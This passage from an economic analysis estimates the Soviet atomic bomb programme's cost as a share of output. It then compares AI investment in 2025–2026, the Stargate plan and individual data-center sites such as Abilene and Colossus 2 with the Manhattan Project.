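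Much of the uranium came from abroad. Batyuk (2016), in *Начало советско-американской ядерной гонки (1945–1949 годы)* ("The Start of the Soviet-American Nuclear Race"), reports that mines in Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria, Poland and the Soviet zone of Germany produced 60 tonnes in 1946 and 1,640 tonnes in 1950, when Soviet mines produced 417 tonnes. He calls these tonnes of ore, but they must be tonnes of uranium contained in the ore, since 1,640 tonnes of ordinary ore would have yielded only a few tonnes of metal. The foreign mines' share in 1950 was therefore 80 percent, the figure Artemov also gives for the programme's supply. Any mining costs the host countries bore were part of the cost of the bombs but do not belong in a share of Soviet output.

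### The arsenal years, 1950 to 1954

According to an archival figure cited by Artemov, the First Chief Directorate and the Second, which ran uranium mining, received up to 4 percent of the capital investment of all Soviet ministries and agencies in the early 1950s. This figure is not comparable to the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent share of national output, because investment is only a fraction of national output and the figure covers years after the first Soviet test.

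In October 1949 the Soviet government adopted a five-year plan to produce 153 bombs by the end of 1954. The plan first allowed 20 billion rubles of capital investment, which the government raised to 27 billion a year later. Artemov adds that actual spending was higher still, and that the country had about 150 warheads in 1954.

Converting the 4 percent to a share of national output requires two assumptions. The first is that the ministries' capital investment equalled 10 to 25 percent of national output. A quarter would be high even for a country industrialising by force, and the low end allows for investment made outside the ministries, such as by collective farms.

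The second assumption is that running costs were between half and all of investment, which seems reasonable. At the Manhattan Project, running costs were a little over a third of the cost of plant, but the Soviet factories of the early 1950s had been operating for longer and the Soviet programme also ran large mines. If the programme's 145,000 direct employees had earned as much as the student on his placement, their pay alone would have been about 3 billion rubles a year, more than half of the 5.4 billion a year in the revised investment plan.

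| Step | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic share of ministries' capital investment | 4% | 4% | Artemov's upper figure |
| Ministries' investment as a share of output | 10% | 25% | Assumption |
| Atomic investment as a share of output | 0.4% | 1.0% | First row times second |
| Running costs, relative to atomic investment | 50% | 100% | Assumption |
| Atomic programme as a share of output | 0.6% | 2.0% | Investment plus running costs |

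The true figure is more likely to be in the lower half of this range, because the programme received at most 4 percent and an investment share of 25 percent is a high estimate. The estimate used here is therefore about 1 percent.

Employment figures give a partial check. Besides the 145,000 direct employees, Artemov counts 190,000 people in the mines and ore-processing plants of eastern Europe. Another 260,000 worked for Glavpromstroy, the interior ministry's construction organisation and the programme's main builder. They included prisoners, military builders and nominally free workers, and most of the nominally free workers were former prisoners.

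The programme's direct employees made up 0.2 percent of Soviet workers, if the workforce was about 80 million. Including the whole construction organisation raises the share to 0.5 percent, although some of its people may have been working on other projects. At its peak, the Manhattan Project's share of US output was about twice its share of employment, counting construction workers. The same ratio would put the Soviet programme at up to 1 percent of output, but the ratio was probably lower in the Soviet Union, where builders used more labour and less machinery.

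The Soviet programme of the early 1950s is better compared with American nuclear spending in the same years than with the Manhattan Project. By then the Soviet Union was producing bombs in series and developing a hydrogen bomb, and the United States was also enlarging its arsenal.

### The years before the first test

The programme's total cost in rubles for 1945 to 1949 is not well established, so an estimate has to start from the factories. Soviet planners chose three ways to make bomb material, all of which the Americans had used. Combine 817, in the Urals, would make plutonium, Combine 813 would enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion, and Combine 814 would enrich it electromagnetically. According to Artemov, the planners expected the three plants to cost roughly the same to build.

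Beria visited the diffusion plant in September 1949, a few weeks after the test, because it was failing to produce uranium of the required quality. By then the state had put "billions of rubles" into it. If that means 2 to 4 billion, the low case is two plants at 2 billion rubles each, or 4 billion, and the high case is three plants at 4 billion each, or 12 billion. The low case leaves out the electromagnetic plant because its first section opened only at the end of 1950, so much of its cost probably came after the test.

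If mines, laboratories and running costs added 50% to the low estimate and doubled the high one, the total would be 6 to 24 billion rubles, or 1.5 to 6 billion a year over four years.

The figures for the early 1950s allow an estimate of national output in rubles. If 5.4 billion rubles a year was 4 percent of ministries' investment, that investment was 135 billion. If that was between 10 and 25 percent of output, annual output was between 540 billion and 1,350 billion rubles. Assuming output was also in this range in the late 1940s, the atomic programme took between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of it a year. This further assumption is uncertain because production and prices were changing.

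A different method helps to narrow this wide range. The Manhattan Project cost about 1 percent of one year's American output in total. If Soviet output was between a quarter and a third of American output, and the Soviet programme needed the same quantity of labour and materials, the programme would have cost 3 to 4 percent of one year's Soviet output, or between 0.7 and 1 percent a year over four years.

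That is probably too high for the period before the test. The Manhattan Project had all its main plants working by 1945, whereas the Soviet Union could not produce enough plutonium for one bomb until May 1949, as Batyuk notes, and neither of its uranium plants was yet delivering weapons material. But Soviet industry was less productive and may have needed more labour and materials to build the same plant. Half a percent a year is a sensible middle estimate. The pertinent comparison is with the Manhattan Project's average share of 0.2 percent, not its peak of 0.4 percent, and it suggests a burden two or three times as heavy, though the evidence is too weak to rule out roughly equal burdens.

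### What espionage saved

Soviet spies supplied detailed information about the American plutonium bomb, and the programme's leaders decided to copy it. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa objected that a country following foreign designs would never catch up. Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the programme, thought that looking for a separate approach would raise the risk of failure and delay the bomb indefinitely, and Stalin agreed. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, later called the first Soviet bomb a copy of the American one and defended the choice as a way to save time.

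According to an official history from the Russian atomic ministry, quoted by Batyuk, intelligence prevented several mistakes, greatly shortened the work and reduced the cost of research and development. The history gives no figure for the saving. Zhang (2023) writes that there is still no systematic account of the role of intelligence, even though archives have released hundreds of documents about it.

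Los Alamos and the separately listed research took 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending. Even if spies had supplied all of that work, a Soviet programme with the same pattern of costs would still have had to pay for the other 92 percent. The possible saving from espionage was somewhat larger than 8 percent, because the cost of the American factories includes some process research, but most of the money went on construction and equipment that documents could not replace.

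*Интервью с А.К. Чернышевым*, an interview published by the Moscow research organisation PIR Center (2023), makes the same division. Chernyshev says that the Soviet Union received the bomb's "physical scheme" from abroad, while its own engineers created the reactors and the production technology. He also mentions the B-29 bomber. Stalin told the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy it in June 1945, and the copy appeared in 1947. Soviet engineers needed about two years to reproduce an aircraft they could take apart, and they had no American reactor or enrichment plant to study in the same way.

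Uranium was a more basic obstacle. In April 1945 the Soviet uranium mines had 565 workers, including builders, and donkeys and sometimes camels carried the ore out of the Pamir mountains. Kurchatov needed about 50 tonnes of pure uranium for a small research reactor. Soviet teams searching defeated Germany found about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds, some of which the Germans had taken from occupied Belgium. Shamberg describes how a plant near Moscow turned this material into metal for the reactor. The reactor started up on 25 December 1946 with 45 tonnes of uranium and about 400 tonnes of graphite. To make graphite that was pure enough, a Moscow electrode factory had to change its process and replace all its equipment.

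German specialists also helped, and about 300 were in the Soviet Union by the end of 1948. Soviet writers claim that their engineers worked out how to produce uranium metal in six months, compared with 23 in the United States. Captured uranium and German expertise account for some of that difference, so the time saved can't all be credited to spying.

Despite its intelligence on the American project, the Soviet Union also had to pay for several methods at once. The planners knew that the Americans had used more than one method but not which would be cheapest to run, so they built the plants to find out. The electromagnetic plant proved so expensive that the government closed it and gave its buildings and equipment to a new factory for assembling bombs.

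Gaseous diffusion took even more development. Large engineering works in Gorky and Leningrad each built 20 diffusion machines of their own design by the end of 1946. The Gorky machines won the first competition and equipped the first part of the plant. The Leningrad works then reorganised, won the next round and equipped the second part. Between 1946 and 1952 engineers developed more than 40 designs, and 17 went into series production. When Beria visited in September 1949, he gave the plant's managers three months to fix it and hinted that they would otherwise go to prison.

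The bomb tested in August 1949 used plutonium, not enriched uranium. If the planners had been certain that the plutonium route would succeed in time, they could have postponed both uranium plants and saved perhaps half of their construction spending before the test. This uncertainty probably cost them more than the stolen design saved. Espionage mainly saved time and reduced the risk of failure, which mattered more to Stalin than money. A follower in AI likewise saves more on finding out what works than on hardware.

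### What a poorer state could afford

The Soviet Union had recently devoted far larger shares of its output to defence, 17 percent in 1940 and 53 percent in 1944 by Harrison's estimates at 1937 costs. The bomb programme's half a percent, or even 1 percent, was small by comparison, especially as the end of the war was releasing factories, managers and building workers. The difficulty was getting scarce resources such as uranium, electricity, pure materials and skilled people, which the rest of the economy also needed for reconstruction.

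The government got resources for the bomb programme by overruling other ministries. In September 1948 the First Chief Directorate wanted a site for another uranium metal plant and chose a car factory under construction in Novosibirsk. The ministry responsible for the factory had already spent 60 million rubles on it and received no warning. The government ordered that ministry to hand over the site within a month, and the electricity ministry to supply the new plant in full even though western Siberia was short of power. Artemov also quotes draft decrees in which officials acknowledged objections from several ministries and asked for approval anyway.

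A state with perhaps a third of America's output could therefore pay for the bomb by putting it ahead of other needs. It might not have been able to do the same for a programme several times as large, or for several programmes at once, because giving one project priority takes resources from the others. The Soviet programme also relied on forced labour and on control over other countries' mines, so its money cost is a poor guide to what a government without those powers would have had to pay. Even for rockets and military electronics, which were also among its highest priorities, the Soviet leadership used only some of the atomic programme's methods.

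## AI investment as a share of American and world output

Investment in AI inside the United States was between 0.5 and 1 percent of American output in 2025 and will probably be between 1 and 2 percent in 2026. The lower figures come from official statistics on what businesses bought and built in the country, and the higher ones from what the largest technology companies report spending. Even on the lower figures, AI investment in 2025 roughly matched the Manhattan Project's peak of 0.42 percent, and in 2026 it is more than twice that peak.

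Every share below uses the same GDP figures. The quarterly estimates in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* average $30.8 trillion for 2025 and reach $32.5 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that output grew in the third quarter at an annual rate of 6.2 percent before adjusting for inflation, which brings it to about $33 trillion. The average for 2026 should be near $32.7 trillion.

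### Counting what businesses bought and built

The national accounts have no line for AI, so Epoch AI assembles one from computers, data center buildings and networking equipment.

Computers are the largest part of AI investment. American businesses invested $271 billion in computers and related equipment in 2025, and were investing at an annual rate of $406 billion by the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment*. Epoch AI counts only the excess over the 2015 to 2022 trend as AI investment. A straight line through those eight years rises from 0.53 to 0.62 percent of GDP and, if extended, reaches 0.66 percent by early 2026. Epoch AI modelled its subtraction of the trend on work by Federal Reserve economists, who had checked the official computer figures against plans for individual data centers.

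The second part, data center construction, comes directly from the Census Bureau's monthly survey. It covers the building but not the machines inside it.

Investment in networking is harder to estimate because the official figures for communications equipment also include telecoms and office networks. Epoch AI therefore starts from the sales of Arista, a maker of network switches. It takes the 91 percent of Arista's switch revenue that comes from data centers and divides it by Arista's 19 percent share of the world market. This gives a market of about $36 billion a year in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI counts 70 percent of this as American, then adds Nvidia's InfiniBand switches, which connect AI chips in a different way.

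The calculation below is for the first quarter of 2026. It uses the construction figure the Census Bureau first published for April and an approximate allowance for InfiniBand.

| Step | Billions of dollars, annual rate | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All business investment in computers | 384 | 1.21% |
| Minus the 2015–2022 trend | 210 | 0.66% |
| Computers attributed to AI | 174 | 0.55% |
| Data center construction | 51 | 0.16% |
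| Networking equipment | about 30 | 0.1% |
| AI total | about 255 | 0.8% |

This matches the 0.8 percent that Juniewicz (2026) published for Epoch AI in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*. She also puts the total for all computing infrastructure, without subtracting the trend, at about 1.5 percent of GDP.

The same method gives about 0.5 percent for the whole of 2025. Computer spending was only $70 billion above trend that year, about a quarter of the total. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, used a similar method and estimated that above-trend spending on data centers and related technology made American GDP about 0.5 percent larger in the second quarter of 2025. Their estimate also counted software, power construction and research.

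Epoch AI's estimate of AI's share depends on the trend it projects for ordinary computer spending. In 2023 spending on computers fell to 0.54 percent of GDP, well below that trend. If ordinary spending had stayed at that level, AI's share would be a little over 0.1 percentage points higher in both 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate could be too low if companies are cutting other computer spending to pay for AI, or too high if some of the spending above the trend is unrelated to data centers.

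The U.S. Census Bureau has apparently also revised its April 2025 figure for data center construction upward by about a quarter. Electrical Marketing's *Data Centers Still Sizzling with a +28.7% April YOY Spending Increase* reported a rate of $50.7 billion for April 2026, which implies about $40 billion a year earlier. Peck (2026), in *Data center boom stays red-hot*, shows data centers overtaking traditional offices in April 2025. Judging by the private office category in the bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026), the two together ran at about $103 billion a year through most of 2025, so data centers must account for about $50 billion of the current April 2025 figure.

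The revision adds only about 0.05 percentage points to AI's share of GDP. Growth since then has added more, with data center construction reaching an annual rate of $105 billion, or 0.3 percent of GDP, by October 2026.

Klein (2026) calculates in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings together came to 2.5 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024. This excess of 1.2 percentage points differs slightly from Epoch AI's measure, since Klein counts all telecoms equipment and uses a flat average as the baseline, but it is close enough to show that AI investment's share of GDP kept rising after the first quarter. If the fourth quarter resembles the third, the 2026 average will be about 1 percent of GDP, or some $330 billion.

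Klein also finds that software investment has grown at the same pace since ChatGPT's release as before it. That is a good reason to leave software out, as Epoch AI does. Apricitas includes all software investment, which is the main reason its total is as high as 3.5 percent.

### Counting what the companies spend

The more common method divides the total capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies by American GDP. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and more than $515 billion in the first nine months, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of their reports. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) also gives a total of more than $720 billion, nearly three times the 2024 level.

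That is 2.2 or 2.3 percent of American GDP. For 2025, the $359 billion that Axios reported for the same four companies comes to 1.2 percent, while Slok gives 1.4 percent for the hyperscalers. Slok may have included another company or two, and the $359 billion may exclude finance leases, which in effect let a company buy equipment in instalments. Fitzgerald counts these leases for Amazon, and his growth rates imply that the four companies spent about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with $359 billion for the year.

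Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $133 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At an annual rate, that is 1.7 percent of GDP, about twice the 0.8 percent that Epoch AI's method gives for the same quarter.

Spending at foreign sites accounts for the largest part of the gap. If about 70 percent of the companies' spending is in the United States, as Epoch AI assumes for network switches, their American spending is 1.2 percent of GDP.

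Some of what remains has little to do with AI. The hyperscalers were already spending 0.3 percent of GDP in 2019 on ordinary cloud computing, offices and warehouses. Subtracting the American part of that, about 0.2 percent, leaves 1 percent. This allowance may be too small for Amazon, whose cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, reports that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. That total includes warehouses from earlier years, so the AI part of current spending must be larger than a third.

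The four companies' total also leaves out much AI investment, which should make it smaller than Epoch AI's, not larger. Klein adds Oracle and SpaceX and finds that the six companies spent at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter, or 3 percent of American GDP. SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites, so not all of its spending is AI investment. Klein leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, because neither had comparable audited accounts when he wrote. Both rent most of their computing power, but Anthropic told investors that it was buying some equipment directly and developing its own data center infrastructure.

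Leasing also keeps some data center spending out of companies' capital expenditure. Meta owns 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the finished buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. The other owners are paying about $33 billion of that, which will never appear in Meta's capital expenditure. Epoch AI's method includes this spending because the Census Bureau counts construction as it happens, regardless of who pays.

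Adding more companies to the total risks double counting. When Oracle buys chips and rents them to an AI developer, Oracle's purchase is the investment and the developer's rent helps pay for it, so adding the two counts the same chips twice.

After the adjustments for foreign sites and earlier spending, the four companies' figure is still about 0.2 percentage points above Epoch AI's, even though Epoch AI's estimate covers every company. Land and power equipment probably account for some of the gap, since neither is among Epoch AI's three components. Companies may also record some equipment before it enters the official statistics. According to Apricitas, those statistics also measure purchases of computer parts poorly. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

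### Where the 1 percent and the 2 percent came from

The figure of about 1 percent for 2025 comes from Kedrosky's $312 billion, which he got by doubling Nvidia's annualised data center revenue. Official statistics suggest that this is too high for the United States. All American investment in computers, data center buildings and data center networks came to roughly $350 billion that year, so AI would have accounted for nine-tenths of it, leaving only a tenth for ordinary business computing. However, 1 percent is about right as an estimate of the hyperscalers' total spending in the country, because 70 percent of Slok's 1.4 percent is also about 1 percent.

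The research firm TS Lombard forecast the 2 percent figure for 2026. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs 2026) reports that the firm expected $800 billion of spending worldwide, more than 80 percent of it American. Eighty percent of that total is $640 billion, or 2 percent of American GDP for the year. Using Epoch AI's figure of 70 percent instead, the American part would be $560 billion, or 1.7 percent.

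Company spending has risen since that forecast appeared in June. Seventy percent of the six companies' $1 trillion would be 2.1 percent of GDP. Two percent is therefore a reasonable figure for everything large technology companies are now investing in the United States, but it is high for AI alone.

| Method | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment inside the United States, Epoch AI's method | 0.5% | about 1% |
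| Large companies' investment inside the United States, for any purpose | about 1% | 1.6–2% |
| Large companies' worldwide investment, divided by American GDP | 1.2–1.4% | 2.2–2.3% |

### China, the euro area and the world

World output is around $120 trillion a year, so TS Lombard's $800 billion is about 0.7 percent of it. By the third quarter of 2026, the six American companies were spending at a rate of 0.8 percent of world output. That figure excludes Chinese companies but includes some spending on things other than AI, so 0.7 or 0.8 percent is a fair estimate for the world.

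Common estimates put AI investment at 0.4 percent of GDP in China (about $80 billion) and 0.2 percent in the euro area (about $35 billion). These amounts are consistent with TS Lombard's total, which leaves up to $160 billion for the world outside the United States. This is a weak test, because many other pairs of estimates would also be consistent with it.

Capital Economics estimates that AI has added between 0.1 and 0.2 percent to GDP in the euro zone and Britain over the past year. This estimate measures extra output, so it does not confirm the European figure for investment. A region that imports its chips can invest much more in AI than AI adds to its output. If the 0.4 percent figure for China is right, China is devoting about the same share of its economy to AI as the United States devoted to the bomb in 1944.

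### Why imported chips add little to growth

Suppose a company imports $10 billion of servers and pays American builders $2 billion to house them. Investment rises by $12 billion, but statisticians subtract the $10 billion of imports, so GDP rises by only $2 billion. The subtraction removes foreign production already counted in investment, and doesn't mean that importing makes a country poorer. The comparison with the Manhattan Project would count the full $12 billion.

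In the fourth quarter of 2025 American businesses raised their investment in computers by $44 billion at an annual rate, one of the largest increases on record. GDP grew at a rate of 0.5 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product Excluding Final Sales of Computers* shows that it would have grown at a rate of 0.8 percent without computers. That series excludes imports and exports of computers as well as domestic purchases, so imports must have offset the whole increase in investment that quarter. In the third quarter computers added about 0.4 percentage points to growth, which was 4.4 percent with them and 4.0 percent without.

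Hamilton wrote in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI investment was contributing a lot to growth but that imports made the net effect more modest. A month later the government revised the figures for both upward, and Chinn found in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that they were about equal. He noted that construction of data centers and power stations, which his comparison does not separate out, may have a larger effect because less of it is imported.

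Much larger estimates of the contribution to growth usually don't subtract imports. In the best known, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in technology and software contributed 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, reports the objection that much of this technology was imported. Soto and colleagues subtract net imports of computers and still find a meaningful contribution from 2025 to early 2026, though it varies considerably by quarter. Their total includes all software and power facilities, whether or not they are used for AI.

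Growth also depends on the change in investment, not its level. If AI investment stayed at 1 percent of GDP for another year, it would account for only about 1 percent of that year's growth.

### Beside the Manhattan Project

AI investment in 2026 is estimated at 1 to 2 percent of national output, about 2.5 to 5 times the Manhattan Project's share of 0.42 percent in 1944. For 2025 the ratio was between 1 and 2.5. The claim that AI is already five times the size of the bomb project was therefore wrong when it first appeared in 2025, and it is true for 2026 only on the high estimate.

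Klein's excess of 1.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026 is about two and a half times the Manhattan Project's rate of a little under 0.5 percent in its busiest three months.

The Manhattan Project's share of wartime output would equal about $137 billion in 2026. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion this year, Google about $200 billion, Microsoft $170 billion, and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. Relative to the economy, each company's annual investment budget is about as large as the Manhattan Project's or larger, although these budgets are worldwide and include work unrelated to AI.

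The difference grows if the spending lasts. The Manhattan Project averaged 0.21 percent of output over its five years. Slok reports that analysts expect the hyperscalers to spend roughly 3 percent of American GDP a year from 2027 to 2029. If they are right, and 70 percent of the money stays in the United States, the average for 2025 to 2029 would be about 1.8 percent, more than eight times the Manhattan Project's average. The figures for three of those five years are forecasts, and the total would again include spending on things other than AI.

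### One customer and no sales

A share of GDP does not measure what funders expect in return, which differs greatly between AI and the bomb.

The US government was the only customer for the bomb and never expected it to earn any money. Most AI investment is private, and the companies making it expect to recover it from customers. Amazon told investors in October that its cloud business could reach a trillion dollars of revenue a year within five to ten years. Meta said its Muse models were expensive to run, but that it expected to cut the cost more than tenfold within a year and eventually make them highly profitable. These are predictions by managers defending their budgets to shareholders, and revenue may not cover the spending. But a company that stops believing them has a reason to cut its budget, whereas Groves could keep spending for as long as the White House wanted a bomb.

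The AI total also covers much more than creating new models. The same chips can train a model for a few months and then run models for customers long afterwards, and Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years. Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI economy* includes training, research and running finished models in its estimate of American spending on AI computing. That estimate is roughly $250 billion a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?*. This is the cost of using computers, so adding it to the cost of buying them would count the same machines twice.

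Running finished models is a commercial service with no close equivalent in the Manhattan Project. Excluding its cost would make the AI side of the comparison smaller, possibly by a lot. But comparing only AI research with the whole cost of the bomb would be a mistake, because most of that money went to factories. Like data centers, Oak Ridge and Hanford were expensive plants that could produce the same thing repeatedly.

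Commercial investment booms are a better guide to how AI investment might rise and fall. By Slok's figures, investment in telecoms and fibre-optic cable peaked at 1.2 percent of American GDP in 2000 and then collapsed, and housing investment reached 6.6 percent in 2005. Slok compares these with the hyperscalers' worldwide budgets, which makes AI look more than twice as large as the telecoms boom. AI investment inside the United States alone is about the same size as the telecoms boom.

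The bomb project competed mainly with other weapons for resources, whereas AI may be displacing ordinary business investment. Knightley notes that business investment outside technology was lower than a year earlier for six consecutive quarters, from the end of 2024 to the start of 2026, and thinks technology spending has probably crowded it out. Factory construction also fell by 18 percent in the year to September 2026, while private office construction, which includes data centers, rose by 40 percent. The timing fits his explanation, but neither comparison rules out other causes, such as high interest rates or the completion of factories started earlier.

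## Turning Stargate and other announced plans into yearly costs

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centers for OpenAI. Spread evenly, that is about 0.4 percent of American output a year, roughly the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. Actual spending has been much lower. By late 2026 the partners had probably put about a tenth of the money into buildings and chips, and Stargate's share of output for 2026 will be between 0.1 and 0.15 percent.

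OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, as the initial investors in a new company. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. The partners said they would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, presented the full $500 billion as a goal, according to Fortune (2025).

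### From $500 billion to a share of output

Splitting Stargate's $500 billion evenly over four years gives $125 billion a year, or 0.41 percent of GDP in 2025. The average share is slightly lower because the economy will grow. If output rises by 5 percent a year after 2026, the combined GDP of 2025 to 2028 will be about $134 trillion, and $500 billion is 0.37 percent of that.

This is an average, so it should be compared with the Manhattan Project's average.

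| Calculation | Stargate as announced | Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cost over the combined GDP of all its years | 0.37% | 0.21% |
| Whole cost over a single year's GDP | 1.6% | 0.96% |
| Costliest year over that year's GDP | no schedule announced | 0.42% |

Stargate is about 1.7 or 1.8 times as large as the Manhattan Project in either of the first two rows. Comparing Stargate's 1.6 percent with the Manhattan Project's 0.42 percent wrongly makes Stargate look almost four times as large. Tunguz's table has the same error in reverse.

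The match with the Manhattan Project's peak also depends on splitting Stargate's $500 billion evenly over four years. Large construction projects start slowly, so the costliest year would be well above 0.4 percent of national output. The Manhattan Project's peak was twice its average, and the same pattern would give Stargate a peak of about 0.75 percent.

### What a gigawatt costs

Companies usually describe a data center's size by the electrical power it can draw, in gigawatts. Some count only the power for the computers (IT power), while others include cooling and everything else on the site. The total is typically 20 to 40 percent higher than the IT power, so comparing prices per gigawatt is misleading if one uses IT power and the other uses the total.

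Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. The cost per gigawatt of total power is about $30 billion. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt of power for the AI servers alone. That equals about $39 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the estimate has hardly changed.

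Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports a finer breakdown by the research firm Bernstein, which estimates the cost at $35 billion per gigawatt, divided roughly as follows.

| Component | Share of cost | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors | 39% | 13.7 |
| Networking | 13% | 4.6 |
| Other processors and storage | 4% | 1.5 |
| Mechanical and electrical equipment | about 33% | 11.5 |
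| Everything else, including buildings and land | about 11% | 3.7 |

Nvidia's gross profit makes up about 29 percent of a data center's cost, or $10 billion per gigawatt. The cost as a share of GDP therefore overstates the labour and materials that go into the data center.

Bernstein's estimate has changed considerably since then. In June 2026 it was $47 billion for Nvidia's newest chips, according to *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* ("Nvidia Data Center Costs Jump: Does It Still Add Up for the Tech Giants?") (Bu, 2026). By October it was between $34.6 billion and $39.5 billion, depending on the chips, according to *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (JRJ, 2026). Most of the drop came from a lower estimated cost of server racks, after Bernstein revised its assumptions about memory prices and storage.

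Bernstein's October range is about 15 to 30 percent higher than Epoch AI's estimate when both count total power, though it looks close to Epoch AI's unadjusted $38 billion. In Bernstein's June calculation, the racks use only 78 percent of the site's electricity, so the matching Epoch AI figure is $30 billion.

Both estimates are well below the price implied by Stargate's targets. Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* describes the goal as 10 gigawatts for $500 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt, the bottom of Nvidia's range of $50 billion to $60 billion. At Epoch AI's or Bernstein's current prices, 10 gigawatts would cost between $300 billion and $395 billion, so the partners could reach their power target while spending much less than they announced.

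A data center also has a yearly cost of ownership, which spreads the purchase price over the life of the equipment and adds electricity, staff and taxes. Epoch AI estimates this at $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt of IT power, rising to about $13 billion if the computers last only three years. An owner needs that figure to set prices, but it is not comparable to the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent, because the Army's accounts record money as it was spent.

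### Abilene and Colossus 2

Stargate's first site is in Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe has built eight data center buildings. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimated that the site would cost $32 billion and take around two years to build. That is $16 billion a year, or about 0.05 percent of GDP.

The current estimate is close to the original one. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the finished site's cost at $31.2 billion and its IT power at 824 megawatts, or about 1.2 gigawatts of power in total. Construction took longer than planned, about 29 months from land clearing in May 2024 to November 2026. Oracle, which owns the chips, said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Based on how long the earlier ones took, Epoch AI assumes that the last two started up by 1 November, so about $8 billion of the total is inferred.

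Only two of Abilene's buildings, worth $7.8 billion, were running at the end of 2025. If the rest of the cost fell in 2026, Abilene's peak annual cost was 0.07 percent of GDP, about a sixth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. The true figure is probably a little lower, since Oracle and Crusoe must have paid for some of the later buildings in 2025.

Colossus 2, in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and is not part of Stargate. It is slightly larger than Abilene and was built almost twice as fast, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

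| | Abilene | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing began | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| Reached the size below | November 2026 | June 2026 |
| IT power | 824 MW | 946 MW |
| Estimated cost | $31.2 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Cost per year of construction | $13 billion | $28 billion |
| Share of GDP a year | 0.04% | 0.09% |

The difference in yearly share comes almost entirely from speed. Epoch AI applies the same price per gigawatt to every site, so its figures cannot show which company paid less. SpaceXAI had a head start because its site already had a building.

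Colossus 2 has grown since June, and Epoch AI's database now lists it at 1,246 megawatts, which would cost about $47 billion at the same price per megawatt. About $38 billion of that would have come into use in 2026, or 0.12 percent of GDP. A single company has reached more than a quarter of the Manhattan Project's peak share with one site. These figures are approximate, since Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives an 80 percent chance that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

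### What the partners have built

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) surveyed Stargate's seven US sites in April. The estimates below also draw on Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and its companion pages for Milam, Wisconsin and Michigan. The costs for New Mexico and Ohio are the sites' planned power multiplied by Epoch AI's standard price per unit of power.

| Site | Builder | Chip owner | IT power, MW | Full cost, billions of dollars | Latest known progress |
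|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 824 | 31 | Six buildings delivered, two more probably running |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 1,400 | 53 | Construction well underway in October 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK | Oracle | 1,750 | 67 | Foundations in February 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 857 | 33 | First building framed and roofed in March 2026 |
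| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 902 | 34 | Foundations in February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 988 | 37 | Foundations in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | under 300 | under 9 | Some land cleared by February 2026 |

Together the sites would cost about $260 billion, roughly half of the $500 billion. At Bernstein's prices they would cost between $320 billion and $370 billion.

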